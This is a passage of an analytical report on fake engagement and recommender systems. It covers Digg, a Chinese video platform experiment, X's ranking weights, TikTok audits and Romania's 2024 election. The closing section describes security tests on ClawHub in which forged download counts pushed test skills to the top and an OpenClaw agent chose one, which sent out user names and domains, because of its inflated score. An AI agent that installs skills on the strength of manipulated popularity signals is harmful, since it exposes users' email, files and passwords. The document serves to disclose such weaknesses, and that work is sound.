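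### Digg's untrusted votes

Digg, a site where users submitted links and voted them up or down the page, needed credible votes because they were the main thing it offered. Kevin Rose, who founded the site in 2004, bought the brand back in 2025. According to TechSpot, the open test version launched on January 14, 2026, and closed on March 14.

In Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026), the letter that replaced the site, chief executive Justin Mezzell blamed the closure on "an unprecedented bot problem". The company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but it could no longer trust that votes, comments and other engagement were real.

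Mezzell's account suggests that the bots were mainly targeting Google's search results rather than Digg's readers. Spammers noticed within hours that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so a link planted there might raise a website in Google's results even if nobody on Digg clicked on it. Digg's old reputation therefore attracted heavy manipulation when the site had only as many users as a new one. Most links had few real votes, so a handful of fake ones could decide the order, as in the popularity models.

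The letter does not prove that bots closed Digg. Mezzell also wrote that the company had underestimated how attached people were to existing platforms, and Daily Dot quotes another company statement that cites the lack of "the right product-market fit". A site that too few people want may end up with mostly bots because the people have left. Digg published no figures on fake votes, real users or how much the fakes changed the page, so outsiders cannot tell how much bots and weak demand each contributed to the closure. A user who writes the blog Set Side B disputes the company's emphasis on bots and notes that Digg relied on AI for moderation and for summaries that the writer came to resent.

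Digg has since returned with a new source for its rankings. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, the new site follows 1,000 people in AI research, investment and media, whom it selected from the network of connections on X. Ordinary readers no longer have a vote, so opening thousands of accounts on Digg no longer gives anyone extra votes.

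## What a recommender learns from a burst of engagement

On Digg, a fake vote counted directly toward a link's position. A personalized feed also trains on engagement to predict what each viewer will do, so a burst of fake engagement might change recommendations even after it ends. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, an analysis of Twitter's 2023 code release, argues that data matters much more than code. Two models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two trained on different data with the same algorithm.

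### A campaign to send people to bed

The best evidence that a short burst can have a lasting effect comes from real engagement. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyzes an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded clips, most under 30 seconds long, telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group. When one of these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to the clips' ranking scores until one clip appeared in the user's feed. Everyone else got the ordinary ranking.

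Luo and colleagues followed 200,000 users who were active on the first day, half from each group. A reminder clip reached 18.5% of the treated users and 2.3% of the others. The campaign was meant to reduce late-night use, but treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. that week, and 2.18% more time overall. These averages include the four-fifths of treated users who never received a clip. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by about 93% among the people the bonus reached. Live-stream viewing, which the feed's ranking does not control, did not change measurably.

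A typical user receives about 400 videos a day, so the platform had changed at most 0.25% of one day's feed. Even so, the effect lasted for weeks after the bonus ended, according to the weekly figures.

| Treated users compared with the rest | Campaign week | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the app from 1 to 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| Total time on the app | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No reliable difference |

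### Why the effect outlasted the campaign

Luo and colleagues attribute this to forced exploration. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in celebrity videos shows that person few of them, so it rarely collects the responses that would correct the estimate. Changing the recommendations also requires work, such as retraining, so the system does not change in response to weak evidence. The campaign forced it to show videos it would not otherwise have shown, and the responses were strong enough to trigger an update.

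Their model can be written as

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × observed interest

where w is the weight of the new evidence. The system adopts the new estimate only if it differs from the old one by more than some threshold. In an invented example, the old estimate is 0.3, the viewer's real interest is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1. Ordinary feedback with a weight of 0.2 would move the estimate to 0.36, which is too small a change, so nothing happens. Feedback from the campaign with a weight of 0.5 moves it to 0.45, and the system updates. The bonus then ends, but the recommendations continue to follow the new estimate.

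The mix of videos in people's feeds shifted toward categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the experiment, and away from less related ones. Games had made up 3.92% of recommendations, and that share was about 4% higher in relative terms (roughly 4.07%) during the campaign and the next eight weeks. The share of videos about books fell by 2.4%.

Because the platform assigned users at random, the lasting increase in use is well established. The explanation is less certain, since Luo and colleagues could not inspect the model and had to infer what it had learned from its recommendations. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6% in the eight weeks after the campaign, far less than games, which is odd if the model had learned that users were interested in celebrities. People may also get different videos at 3 a.m. than at 8 p.m., so a new habit of staying up late could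 explain both the extra use and the change in the mix of videos, even if the model had learned nothing. Luo and colleagues reject habit because it should repeat old viewing patterns, but that argument doesn't cover a change in the time of day.

They also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the system would be least sure about them. The estimates fit this pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

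### What carries over to fake engagement

In this experiment, unlike in seeding, real people watched the clips and the platform itself raised the clips' scores, which no outsider can do. The treated users' viewing then changed their own recommendations, whereas a fake account's likes mainly change the fake account's feed.

Fake engagement can reach real users only through the parts of the system that users share. Luo and colleagues note that treated users' responses might have affected the other group in this way, by changing how the model represents a video for everyone or by raising a popular clip's score in the common pool. They expect these spillovers to have been small because only a tenth of users were treated and each user's recommendations depend mostly on that user's own history. A seeder's influence is limited for the same reasons, since a seeder's accounts are usually a far smaller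 share of the platform. But a new post has almost no history, so a few dozen fake interactions can supply most of the data about it.

The campaign also seems to have uncovered a real interest among viewers. If they had swiped the clips away, the same process would have lowered the estimate. Fake accounts can make up for a lack of real interest, at least for a while. In the example above, if real interest is only 0.05 and fake accounts supply half of the responses, all enthusiastic, a system that pools the responses observes an interest of about 0.53 and raises its estimate from 0.3 to 0.41.

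When the fake engagement stops, poor responses from real viewers lower the recommender's estimate of an item's appeal again. But a good item that is rarely shown gets few responses that could correct a low estimate, so fake engagement should have its longest effect on items that real people would like but the recommender has neglected.

Ending the cause of a burst of engagement does not undo the model update that followed, and this is the point that carries over most directly to fake popularity. Many platforms delete fake accounts weeks later, when they may have already trained their models on those accounts' likes. Luo and colleagues note that their platform updated its models in batches, not in real time, so fake accounts that a platform catches before the next batch should do less harm.

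### One bot in the training data

*Indirect causal influence of a single bot on opinion dynamics* (Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian, 2022) simulates 100 agents who share a recommender with one bot. Any agent can see any other agent's opinion if the recommender selects it. The agents' opinions start at around 0.4 on average, while the bot always expresses 0.8. The bot has no direct link to any agent, so its posts appear only if the recommender picks them.

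In each round, every agent receives a feed of other agents' opinions and decides whether to engage with them. The chance of engaging with an opinion equals its distance from the agent's own, on the assumption that people react more to surprising or extreme content. An agent who engages updates their own opinion. The recommender is a logistic regression, a simple formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It learns from past engagement how the distance between two opinions affects the chance of engagement. Feeds are random for the first ten rounds to provide initial training data, and the recommender chooses them for the remaining 90.

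The researchers ran each simulation with and without a bot, starting from the same random seed. The bot moved the average opinion by about 5%. They conclude that a bot can influence people it never interacts with, both by distorting what the recommender learns about everyone and by influencing agents who then influence others.

The simulation supports the first half of that claim only weakly. About 2.5 agents engaged with the bot in each round, which adds up to about 225 engagements among 100 agents over 90 rounds, so many of them probably encountered the bot directly. Pescetelli and colleagues did not test a bot whose behavior trains the recommender but whose posts never appear in feeds, so we can't tell from the result how much of the shift came from the training data. Individual opinions differed between the two runs by 33 to 48 percentage points, far more than the average opinion did,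 which suggests that many individual changes canceled out.

The bot also had favorable conditions. It made up 1% of the population, the recommender considered only the distance between opinions, and the engagement rule rewarded a bot with an extreme view. The simulation shows that a single account can matter in such a system, but it is a poor guide to how much influence one would have on a platform with millions of users.

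### Boosting an item on other people's behalf

Some real users try to influence what a recommender shows other people. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 users of platforms with recommenders, 32 of whom had interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence other people's feeds. Some movements ask supporters to engage with authors whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. These accounts are real, but their engagement does not reflect their tastes, so the recommender receives a signal similar to fake engagement.

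Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that compresses a table of users' ratings into a few patterns of taste. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value, and the recommender drops patterns weaker than a cutoff. If a small group's taste has nothing in common with the mainstream's, its pattern may fall below the cutoff. The recommender then suggests popular items that the group's members don't like.

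For example, five readers give a niche book a rating of 5 and rate nothing else. The strength of their pattern is √(5 × 5²) = 11.2. If the cutoff is 15, the software drops the pattern and shows them bestsellers. Mainstream readers can help by rating the niche book highly too. Provided the mainstream patterns are much stronger, Fedorova and colleagues guarantee success if

b × r² + g − r × v × √n > c²

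Here b is the number of boosters, r is the rating they give the niche book, and g is the sum of its real fans' squared ratings. Also, n is the number of mainstream books, c is the cutoff, and v is the largest total rating the boosters give any one mainstream book.

Suppose 20 boosters each rate the niche book 4, and their own favorites, which they rate 5, are spread evenly over four bestsellers. Then v is 25, and the left side is 320 + 125 − 200 = 245. This exceeds 15² = 225, so the five fans now get the niche book. With eight boosters, the left side would be only 173, so the boost might still work but wouldn't be guaranteed to. It also wouldn't be guaranteed to work if all 20 boosters loved the same bestseller, because the software might treat the niche book's pattern as part of the bestseller's.

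The boosters' rating must also stay below the rating that every mainstream reader gives their favorite. Otherwise, the software could take the boosters for real fans and recommend the niche book to them.

The boost corrects the software's estimate of the five real fans' taste, and in the end only they receive the book. Twenty fake accounts with the same ratings would have the same effect, which would help the fans but disappoint a seeder who wants a mass audience.

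Fake accounts must resemble mainstream readers to reach them. Imagine 100 real readers who have each rated one bestseller 5 and nothing else, and 25 fake accounts that have rated both that bestseller and a promoted book 5. If the software compresses all these ratings into a single pattern, it predicts that each real reader would rate the bestseller 4.7 and the promoted book about 1.1, although none of them has rated the promoted book. With only one fake account, the promoted book's predicted rating is 0.05. Even with 25, a recommender that shows one item would still show the bestseller, but a feed with dozens of places might have room for both.

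Fedorova and colleagues also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where readers list and rate books. They trained a small language model to recommend young-adult books from 2015, then retrained it on altered data in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books had added niche books and authors to their lists. Recommendations for the niche readers improved significantly, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed. Because so many readers' lists were altered, this is a poor test of what a few hundred accounts could do.

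Like hostile fake accounts, such campaigns also raise a platform's total engagement, so it may have little reason to object.

### What a cluster of replies does to a score on X

X's published code allows a more concrete calculation. It scores each post by a weighted sum of predicted actions, and in 2023 replies had very large weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research center CSMaP, reports that the first release valued a reply as much as 27 retweets. A revised version gave a like 0.5, a retweet 1, a visit to the author's profile 12 and a reply 13.5, according to Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*. A reply that the author engaged with was worth 75, according to Social Media Today, which cites X's documentation. A report from a user had a weight of about −369, according to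 helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*.

In an invented example, 50 fake accounts reply to a post and its author answers them. The recommender then raises its estimate of how likely a real viewer is to join in.

| Predicted action by the viewer | Chance before | Chance after | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 4% | 4% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 0.5% | 1% | 13.5 | 5 |
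| Reply that the author engages with | 0.1% | 0.3% | 75 | Left out |

With the 2023 weights, the score more than doubles, from 0.02 + 0.0675 + 0.075 = 0.16 to 0.02 + 0.135 + 0.225 = 0.38. If the fakes had instead doubled the predicted chance of a like, the score would have risen only to 0.18. With the August 2026 weights for likes and replies, the cluster raises the score by a little over half, from 0.045 to 0.07.

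The weights apply to predicted probabilities rather than actual counts, so the fake replies matter only because the example assumes that they change the predictions. In the August code, a report has a weight of −234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. According to JOPR, many users wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The report weight applies to the predicted chance that a particular viewer will report the post. Reports are rare, so this chance is usually tiny, and with a small weight it would be irrelevant. JOPR adds that coordinated reports could still affect the model's training or X's moderation.

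X added a configuration file with its working weights to its public code on August 13, 2026, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab. The weights change often. By Mick's reading of the early December release, the weight for a like has risen to 0.708. The weight for marking a post as "not interested" has gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. A reply is worth 20 if the viewer and the author follow each other, but this doesn't help a seeder whose targets are strangers.

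The negative weights can easily outweigh the gain from a successful cluster. If the extra exposure annoys people and the predicted chance of "not interested" rises by 0.1 percentage points, the August score in the example falls by 0.043 to 0.027, below the 0.045 it had before the fake replies.

X has also begun to label posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X, if a post is labeled as fishing for replies, its predicted replies no longer count toward its score. Mick could not confirm that this rule is active, because one of its switches is missing from the public code. Other labels cover replies that arrive suspiciously fast and replies that look AI-written.

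Mick also found places outside the weighted formula where actual likes matter. A post's first like and its 32nd each open another way for strangers to find it. Early likes also help decide which new post from a smaller account the software tries out on strangers, a trial limited to the post's first two hours or 200 views. A few dozen early fake likes could therefore help a post more than thousands later, unless X first discounts likes from suspicious accounts, which Mick does not address.

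### How quickly TikTok learns a taste

A seeder who wants fake accounts to resemble a target group needs the recommender to place them in that group. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, an audit by Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025), suggests that this takes an hour or two. Between June and August 2024, they ran 42 automated accounts, each with an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model read each video's description and hashtags to judge whether it matched the account's interest. If it did, the account liked the video, rewatched it one to three times and followed its creator. If not, the account moved on after 5% to 10% of the video. Most accounts ran for about a week and watched around 3,000 videos.

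TikTok's feed began to favor videos matching an account's interests after an average of 66 videos for gaming accounts, 93 for accounts with both interests and 140 for food accounts. Baumann and colleagues treat 200 videos as about an hour and a half of browsing. Over the whole run, gaming made up 67% of the videos shown to gaming accounts, and food made up 52% of those shown to food accounts. In individual gaming runs, food made up only 2% to 4% of the videos.

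The accounts signaled their interests more consistently than most people do, so a real person's feed might adapt more slowly. The audit measured only how each account's behavior affected its own feed, so it provides no evidence that the accounts' likes changed what anyone else saw.

The experiment by Baumann and colleagues shows that automated accounts can easily and convincingly imitate users with particular interests. The researchers also wanted to run accounts with no particular interest, but TikTok removed them during the experiment.

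### From fake accounts to real viewers

The same speed protects real viewers. If a recommender knows what someone likes after 100 videos, that person's own behavior quickly outweighs what strangers have done. In the TikTok audit, the videos in an account's feed had fewer likes as the feed matched the account's interests more closely. The software chose less popular videos because they fit better, so a high like count was not decisive. About a third of the gaming accounts' feed still covered other topics, which leaves some room for seeded videos outside a viewer's interests.

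Clustering by taste limits the spread in a similar way. Fakes that behave like gaming fans may get a promoted video recommended to other gaming fans, but they do little to get it recommended to people who watch cooking videos. To reach a broad audience, a seeder has to build a separate group of fakes for each taste. That takes more work, though perhaps not much more, since software did all the watching and choosing for the audit accounts.

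Counting watch time makes a weak post harder to disguise. On the Chinese platform, a video's score included predicted viewing time as well as likes and shares. X's August code adds 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing time, so ten seconds add 0.04, twice as much as a 4% chance of a like, although JOPR cautions that the model may scale the two predictions differently. Fake accounts can let a video play to the end, as the TikTok accounts did, but real viewers will still leave early if it bores them.

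Real viewers' responses are the strongest limit on the effect of fake likes, but they take time to work. In a simple case, 20 of a post's first 200 viewers are fake and like it, while only 1% of the real viewers do, giving the post a like rate of about 11%. If the software ranked posts by like rate alone, it would stay ahead of a rival with a steady rate of 4% until about 460 more real people had seen it, or about 23 for each fake like.

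The same 20 fake likes keep a better post ahead for longer. If 3% of real viewers like it, it stays ahead of its rival for about 1,740 more views. If 5% do, it never falls behind, and the fake likes have only brought forward an audience it could have earned. A seeder with a dull post can start again with a new one, but each attempt would be less effective if the recommender also considered the author's earlier posts.

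## TikTok and Romania's 2024 presidential election

Real viewers can correct a false lead, but an election may take place before they do. The best-known alleged case of coordinated engagement using a recommender to promote a candidate is that of Călin Georgescu, a little-known independent who won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with 22.94% of the vote. Polls had put him below 1% around the start of November, at 6.2% in mid-November and at 10.6% a few days before the vote, according to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024). The service attributed his rise to a coordinated campaign, mainly on TikTok, that exploited the app's recommendation algorithm.

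### From the first round to the courts

On December 4, President Klaus Iohannis released five declassified reports from Romanian agencies (Euronews, 2024). Two days later, the Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the first round, partly because of the agencies' findings, according to *TikTok and the Romanian elections* (Albert, 2024). Nicușor Dan won the rerun in May 2025.

In November 2026, Dan's office restated the court's three grounds in reply to a critical report from the opposition party AUR. Rachieru (2026), in *Presidential Administration responds to AUR report*, lists them:

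- Opaque use of digital technology and social media algorithms gave one candidate a large advantage in online exposure.
- Unlabeled election advertising did the same.
- One candidate declared no campaign spending despite heavy exposure.

Unlabeled and undeclared videos by real influencers could satisfy all three, so the ruling did not depend on fake accounts. Dan's office conceded that the court's evidence was incomplete at the time but said later checks had confirmed it. It also argued that the court did not need to measure the campaign's effect, since a candidate who polled at 3% two weeks before the election had won 23%. Whatever the argument's legal merit, the jump alone does not show what caused it. Fake likes, paid influencers or a late wave of enthusiasm could each produce such a jump, as could polls that missed many of his supporters.

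Russia's role is also unsettled. Dan said on November 27, 2026, that undeclared spending, not Russian influence, was the reason for the annulment (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). He then clarified that this did not rule out Russian attempts at manipulation (ACTMedia, 2026, *Decision to annul elections was not based directly on Russian interference*). On December 3, he said that a report he had promised a year and a half earlier would detail Georgescu's connections with Russia (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*).

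The European Commission opened its case on December 17, 2024, under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks* (European Commission, 2024) lists coordinated manipulation of the recommender and political advertising among the case's focuses. The case was still open in October 2026. TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover, but the Commission had not found it in breach, according to Hodea (2026), in *TikTok riscă o amendă de până la 6% din cifra de afaceri*. Sîrbu (2026), in *UE acuză TikTok că încalcă regulile europene cu efectul „vizuină de iepure”*, describes a preliminary finding against TikTok in November 2026, but it concerned "rabbit holes" of similar content, not the election.

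Georgescu was under house arrest in early December 2026. *Câți ani ar putea petrece la închisoare Călin Georgescu* (Dobran, 2026) reports that he faced four criminal cases, three of them already in court, and that none had produced a final verdict. Two of the charges do not depend on how TikTok ranked his videos. One concerns an alleged fraud of more than 1.1 million euros. The other, *Călin Georgescu a ajuns la Curtea de Apel București* (Buciu, 2026) reports, is complicity in an attempt against the constitutional order.

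### The alleged network of 25,000 accounts

The intelligence service described a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active on November 11, about two weeks before the vote. It included 797 accounts created since 2016 that had done almost nothing until then.

The service found that the accounts did not share IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. VSquare, an investigative outlet, reported that the separate addresses helped the network avoid detection as a botnet. That may be true, but 25,000 real supporters using their own phones would also have had mostly separate addresses.

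Organizers coordinated the campaign on the messaging app Telegram. They used a channel called @propagatorcg to tell subscribers which videos to repost and which hashtags and emoji to use. They also explained how to alter a clip so that TikTok would treat it as original. The channel had 1,088 subscribers on election day and 5,005 a week later, so most subscribers joined after Georgescu had won.

The service summarized data that TikTok gave the Romanian authorities on November 28. Apparently, 1,183 accounts used the hashtag #CG11 in all their videos (the unofficial English translation runs the figure together with a list number). Of these, 76 existed only to promote Georgescu, and most of the others belonged to real people who had posted voluntarily. Real volunteers made up 87% or 94% of the group, depending on how the service counted other recently created accounts. Another 83 accounts posted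 2,912 comments that combined his name with particular emoji. His official account wrote 23% of them, and the others wrote an average of about 27 each, which a keen volunteer could easily post by hand.

These two groups total at most about 1,300 accounts, a twentieth of the alleged network. The note does not break down the other accounts in this way, so it does not establish how many of the 25,000 were fake.

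Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025), an opinion piece, dismisses the documents altogether. One of its objections is that 797 accounts supposedly existed before TikTok launched under that name. This objection is weak, because the translated note dates the accounts to "since 2016", and TikTok absorbed the accounts of an older app, Musical.ly, in 2018. The piece's argument that a Telegram group of 1,088 people is normal for a political campaign is stronger.

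The evidence of foreign involvement is also weaker than early coverage suggested. A second note from the Romanian Intelligence Service (2024) mentions methods typical of a state-sponsored attacker, but in a passage about a cyberattack on the electoral authority. The Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis* cites another suggestion in the documents that a "state actor" may have orchestrated the accounts, and the assessment that a skilled digital marketing firm was probably behind the campaign. VSquare later reported that nobody had been able to prove the alleged Russian influence.

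### Real influencers, paid to describe an unnamed candidate

Payments to influencers are better documented than fake likes. The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note*, one of the declassified documents, covers more than 100 influencers with roughly eight million active followers. An online marketplace that matches advertisers with small influencers listed a request for videos about the ideal president, with instructions and hashtags, including one that translates as "balance and verticality". Individual videos drew between 1,000 and 500,000 views, and most were not labeled as advertising.

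The videos generally did not name Georgescu. Commenters added his name underneath, and the ministry saw signs that some used fake accounts created for that purpose. Most influencers did not know whom they were promoting, and many deleted their posts when they found out. Slides published by the European Digital Media Observatory, EDMO (2025), give a somewhat different version, in which scripts described Georgescu as the ideal candidate and several influencers disclosed they had been paid.

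If the ministry is right, this was an efficient use of fake accounts, because real influencers supplied the audience and the fake accounts only had to name the candidate in the comments. A viewer who saw 30 comments naming the same man might think 30 strangers supported him. Hiding the video's like count would not have prevented that. The comments may also have raised the videos in the ranking, but they could have influenced viewers without doing so.

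The campaign was cheap. The marketplace paid influencers about 400 lei for every 20,000 followers. Together they had eight million followers, so one video from each would have cost about 160,000 lei (32,000 euros).

The National Liberal Party, which ran its own candidate against Georgescu, may have paid for the hashtag campaign. In December 2024, the Romanian investigative outlet Snoop reported that the country's tax authority had traced the campaign's funding to the party. The party said it had commissioned a campaign to encourage voting and that others had hijacked it. This fits the ministry's observation that the campaign's stated goal was to encourage voting. It also weakens the ministry's comparison with a Russian campaign in Ukraine that paid small influencers to follow a script, because a commercial agency could use the same method for an ordinary client.

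Who paid the influencers matters for the law and for judging whether anyone planned the help Georgescu received, but it has much less effect on the ranking, because a recommender receives the same clicks and watch time whoever pays.

Separately, a TikTok user called "bogpr" paid $381,000 to users who promoted Georgescu between October 24 and November 24. TikTok confirmed the payments and identified the user as Bogdan Peșchir. The total is more than ten times the estimated cost of one round of influencer videos. The payments are good evidence that Georgescu's declaration of zero spending left out a lot of outside support, but they are no evidence that Peșchir bought fake engagement.

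### What TikTok removed

TikTok initially said it had no evidence of covert influence operations or foreign interference in the election, according to itmania.ro. It had removed more than 150 accounts impersonating Georgescu and 650 impersonating other candidates.

According to its later report, as summarized by InfoRadar (2025), a website of Romania's defense ministry, TikTok removed six covert networks aimed at Romanians between September and December 2024. Their fake accounts supported several candidates, Georgescu in particular. The largest network had more than 27,000 accounts, and TikTok removed it only in December, after the first round. It may be the network of 25,000 accounts that the intelligence service reported, but that is a guess based on its size.

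TikTok also reported removing 92,958 fake accounts, 616,548 fake likes and just over a million fake followers in Romania. Its early statement had put the number of deleted fake likes at more than seven million, perhaps because it covered a different period. These totals cover all content, so they don't show how many of the likes went to Georgescu's videos. They probably also undercount fake engagement, since nearly all of what NATO's researchers bought on TikTok in 2024 was still there a month later.

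The removals establish that fake accounts worked in Georgescu's favor while people were voting, but not whether those accounts changed what TikTok showed real people. Two of the declassified documents give conflicting accounts on that point. The intelligence service described a fully active network from November 11. The interior ministry, which analyzed public metrics, found no artificial amplification on TikTok up to November 24, although it found a sharp rise in Georgescu's numbers from November 13. It dated the surge to hundreds of millions of views to after November 25. By then he had won the first round and people had a reason to look him up, so view totals that include those days exaggerate what voters had seen.

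### Real demand and missing labels

Some of Georgescu's support predated the 2024 campaign. Several Telegram groups that promoted him dated from September 2022, and TikTok found a campaign on his behalf in 2020 and judged it suspicious the following year. By TikTok's count, most accounts that used his campaign hashtag belonged to volunteers. Almost a quarter of voters chose him, whatever had brought him to their attention.

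Real demand and fake engagement can also work together. If many Romanians were ready to like Georgescu's videos but rarely saw them on TikTok, a small burst of fake engagement could have prompted the recommender to test the videos on more people. Engagement from real viewers would then have spread them further. The Chinese platform's campaign with celebrity clips worked roughly this way. TikTok's feed can adapt to a new interest within a couple of hours of viewing.

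The intelligence service also raised the possibility that TikTok's moderation favored Georgescu, which could have increased his reach without fake engagement. On November 20, Romania's electoral bureau ordered the removal of his election material that lacked the legally required identification code. TikTok confirmed two days later that it had blocked the posts in Romania, but the service found some still visible on election day. According to the service, TikTok classified posts from his network as entertainment and showed them without restriction, while it heavily filtered his rivals' posts. If so, a video from his network would have reached more people than an equally popular video from a rival's.

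VIGINUM (2025), the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, describes the episode as a sophisticated manipulation of TikTok's algorithm, but its account is not fully independent because it cites the Romanian service's first note. EPDE's *The inauthentic network industry on TikTok* (2025), from a European network of election observers, describes an explosion of disguised, coordinated content in Romanian politics since then, which suggests that campaigners there think the method works. But campaigns also buy things that don't work, so their spending is weak evidence that the method affects TikTok's ranking.

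### The records that would separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a different pattern, so to test them TikTok would need to break down each video's engagement by account type, hour by hour, and match it with the number of times the feed then showed the video.

| Main cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Fake engagement | Fake accounts engage first, and impressions then rise more than for similar videos without a burst |
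| Organized volunteers | The same sequence, but the early engagement comes from people with ordinary account histories |
| Paid influencers | Views come mostly from the influencers' usual audiences, and searches for Georgescu follow |
| Real demand | Ordinary viewers watch to the end and like at high rates before any burst |
| Missing labels | His unlabeled videos get more impressions than rivals' labeled videos with equal engagement |

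In an invented example, two Georgescu videos each have 1,000 views and 40 real likes after an hour. The first then gets 500 likes from fake accounts. If TikTok's feed shows the first video 60,000 times over the next day and the second 20,000 times, the fake likes appear to have added 40,000 impressions, or 80 each. If it shows both 20,000 times, the fake likes added none, perhaps because TikTok had already discounted them.

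A single pair of videos could be misleading, because operators might choose videos that are already taking off. An analyst would need many pairs with similar growth before the burst, and would also have to separate impressions in the feed from views that came through searches, shared links and news coverage.

No outside researcher is known to have had such records. The published part of the data that TikTok gave the Romanian authorities covers accounts, hashtags, comments and payments. The intelligence service's note cites complaints from European think tanks that TikTok's interface for researchers yields less data than they could collect from its public pages. Two days after the first round, the Romanian digital rights group ApTI warned that the engagement might be organic, paid or fake, and that TikTok's lack of transparency left all three possible.

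There is strong published evidence that organizers coordinated posts for Georgescu and that supporters spent money he did not declare, and fairly strong evidence that fake accounts took part. The evidence neither shows nor rules out that engagement from those accounts caused TikTok's recommender to show him to more voters. Even the amount of fake engagement on his videos is unknown. Any effect had to last only about two weeks to influence the vote, so removing the largest network in December came too late to reduce it. Labeling the paid videos and removing the network in mid-November would have addressed both paid promotion and fake engagement, whichever mattered more.

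The Commission has the best chance of finding out. On December 5, 2024, it ordered TikTok to preserve data on risks to elections held in the EU between November 24 and the end of March 2025, according to European Interest's *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on foreign interference acts*. Almost two years later, it was still asking the company for considerable information and evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

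## When AI agents read the counts

TikTok viewers in Romania saw the suspicious comments themselves, but people increasingly leave choices to AI agents, which are programs built on language models that search, compare, and then install or buy something for a user. An agent uses download counts, star ratings and reviews even though it has no desire to fit in, and a seeder can fake all three.

### Two tests on ClawHub

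OpenClaw is a free AI assistant that runs on the user's computer, takes instructions through messaging apps and often has access to email, files and passwords. Users extend it with skills, packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for tasks such as managing a calendar. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. In early 2026, outsiders could forge the registry's download counts.

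The security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* reports that it showed users a harmless message saying they had been hacked. O'Reilly raised its download count to more than 4,000. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that this took the skill to the top of the download chart, and that developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the test. Chang, Narajala and Habler of Cisco also describe it as the registry's first-ranked skill.

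The security company Silverfort ran a larger test, described in its *Hijacking trust* (2026). The test skill connected OpenClaw to Outlook and also sent Silverfort the user's name and domain. The researchers faked more than 20,000 downloads, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over six days they recorded about 3,900 runs in more than 50 cities, including some runs at public companies. Silverfort reported the flaw on March 16, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it within 24 hours.

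### One number, two routes

ClawHub showed the download count in its search results and used it to order them, so the false number affected people both through the count they saw and through the ranking. O'Reilly told The Stack that the site encouraged users to sort by popularity, and that people assume "popularity equals safety".

When a user asks OpenClaw to find a skill, the agent searches ClawHub, and its language model picks from the results using each skill's name, summary and search score. The score combines how well the skill's text matches the request with how many downloads it has, so a skill can score high because it matches closely or just because it is popular. Hiding the download count on the website would have kept people from being impressed by it, but agents would still have received the inflated score.

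Silverfort tested this once by asking its own OpenClaw agent for a skill to manage email and calendars. The agent chose Silverfort's skill and gave the skill's high score as the reason. But the skill also suited the request, and the researchers did not repeat the test without the false downloads, so the agent might have chosen it anyway.

### How many runs the count earned

Neither test had a control group, so nobody knows how many people would have installed the skills anyway. Silverfort's 3,900 is also a count of runs, not installations, and an agent might use an email skill many times a day. Over six days, 3,900 runs could come from 650 installations running the skill once a day, or from 65 running it ten times a day.

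The false count was probably the main cause, because a new skill with no downloads would have started low in the search results. But many people want to connect an assistant to Outlook, and some would have found the skill anyway by searching for it. A better test would be to publish ten similar harmless skills, raise the counts of five chosen at random and compare the two groups.

False stars and downloads had no measurable benefit for ordinary software packages on GitHub and PyPI, but they also barely changed those packages' rankings, whereas Silverfort's false downloads moved its skill to first place. Even so, Silverfort got only about one run for every five false downloads, though that low yield hardly matters to an attacker who can forge downloads for free.

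The fix made counts harder to forge but, going by Silverfort's description, did not change the ranking rule. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, reports that ClawHub also began to screen skills for malicious code after February 2026. Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked, and ClawHub deleted them. A false count can still promote a harmful skill that passes the screening.

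### Praise without information

False popularity can mislead an agent that reads reviews even if the store displays no counts. In *ANTIDOTE*, Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,085 products and 131,459 reviews from 20 product categories on each of two Chinese shopping sites, JD and Taobao. Their agents search the store for candidates, and a language model then ranks the candidates after reading their descriptions and reviews. Only about 20% of the review text described anything concrete about a product. The rest was mostly general praise and emotion, so a little more of it would not look unusual.

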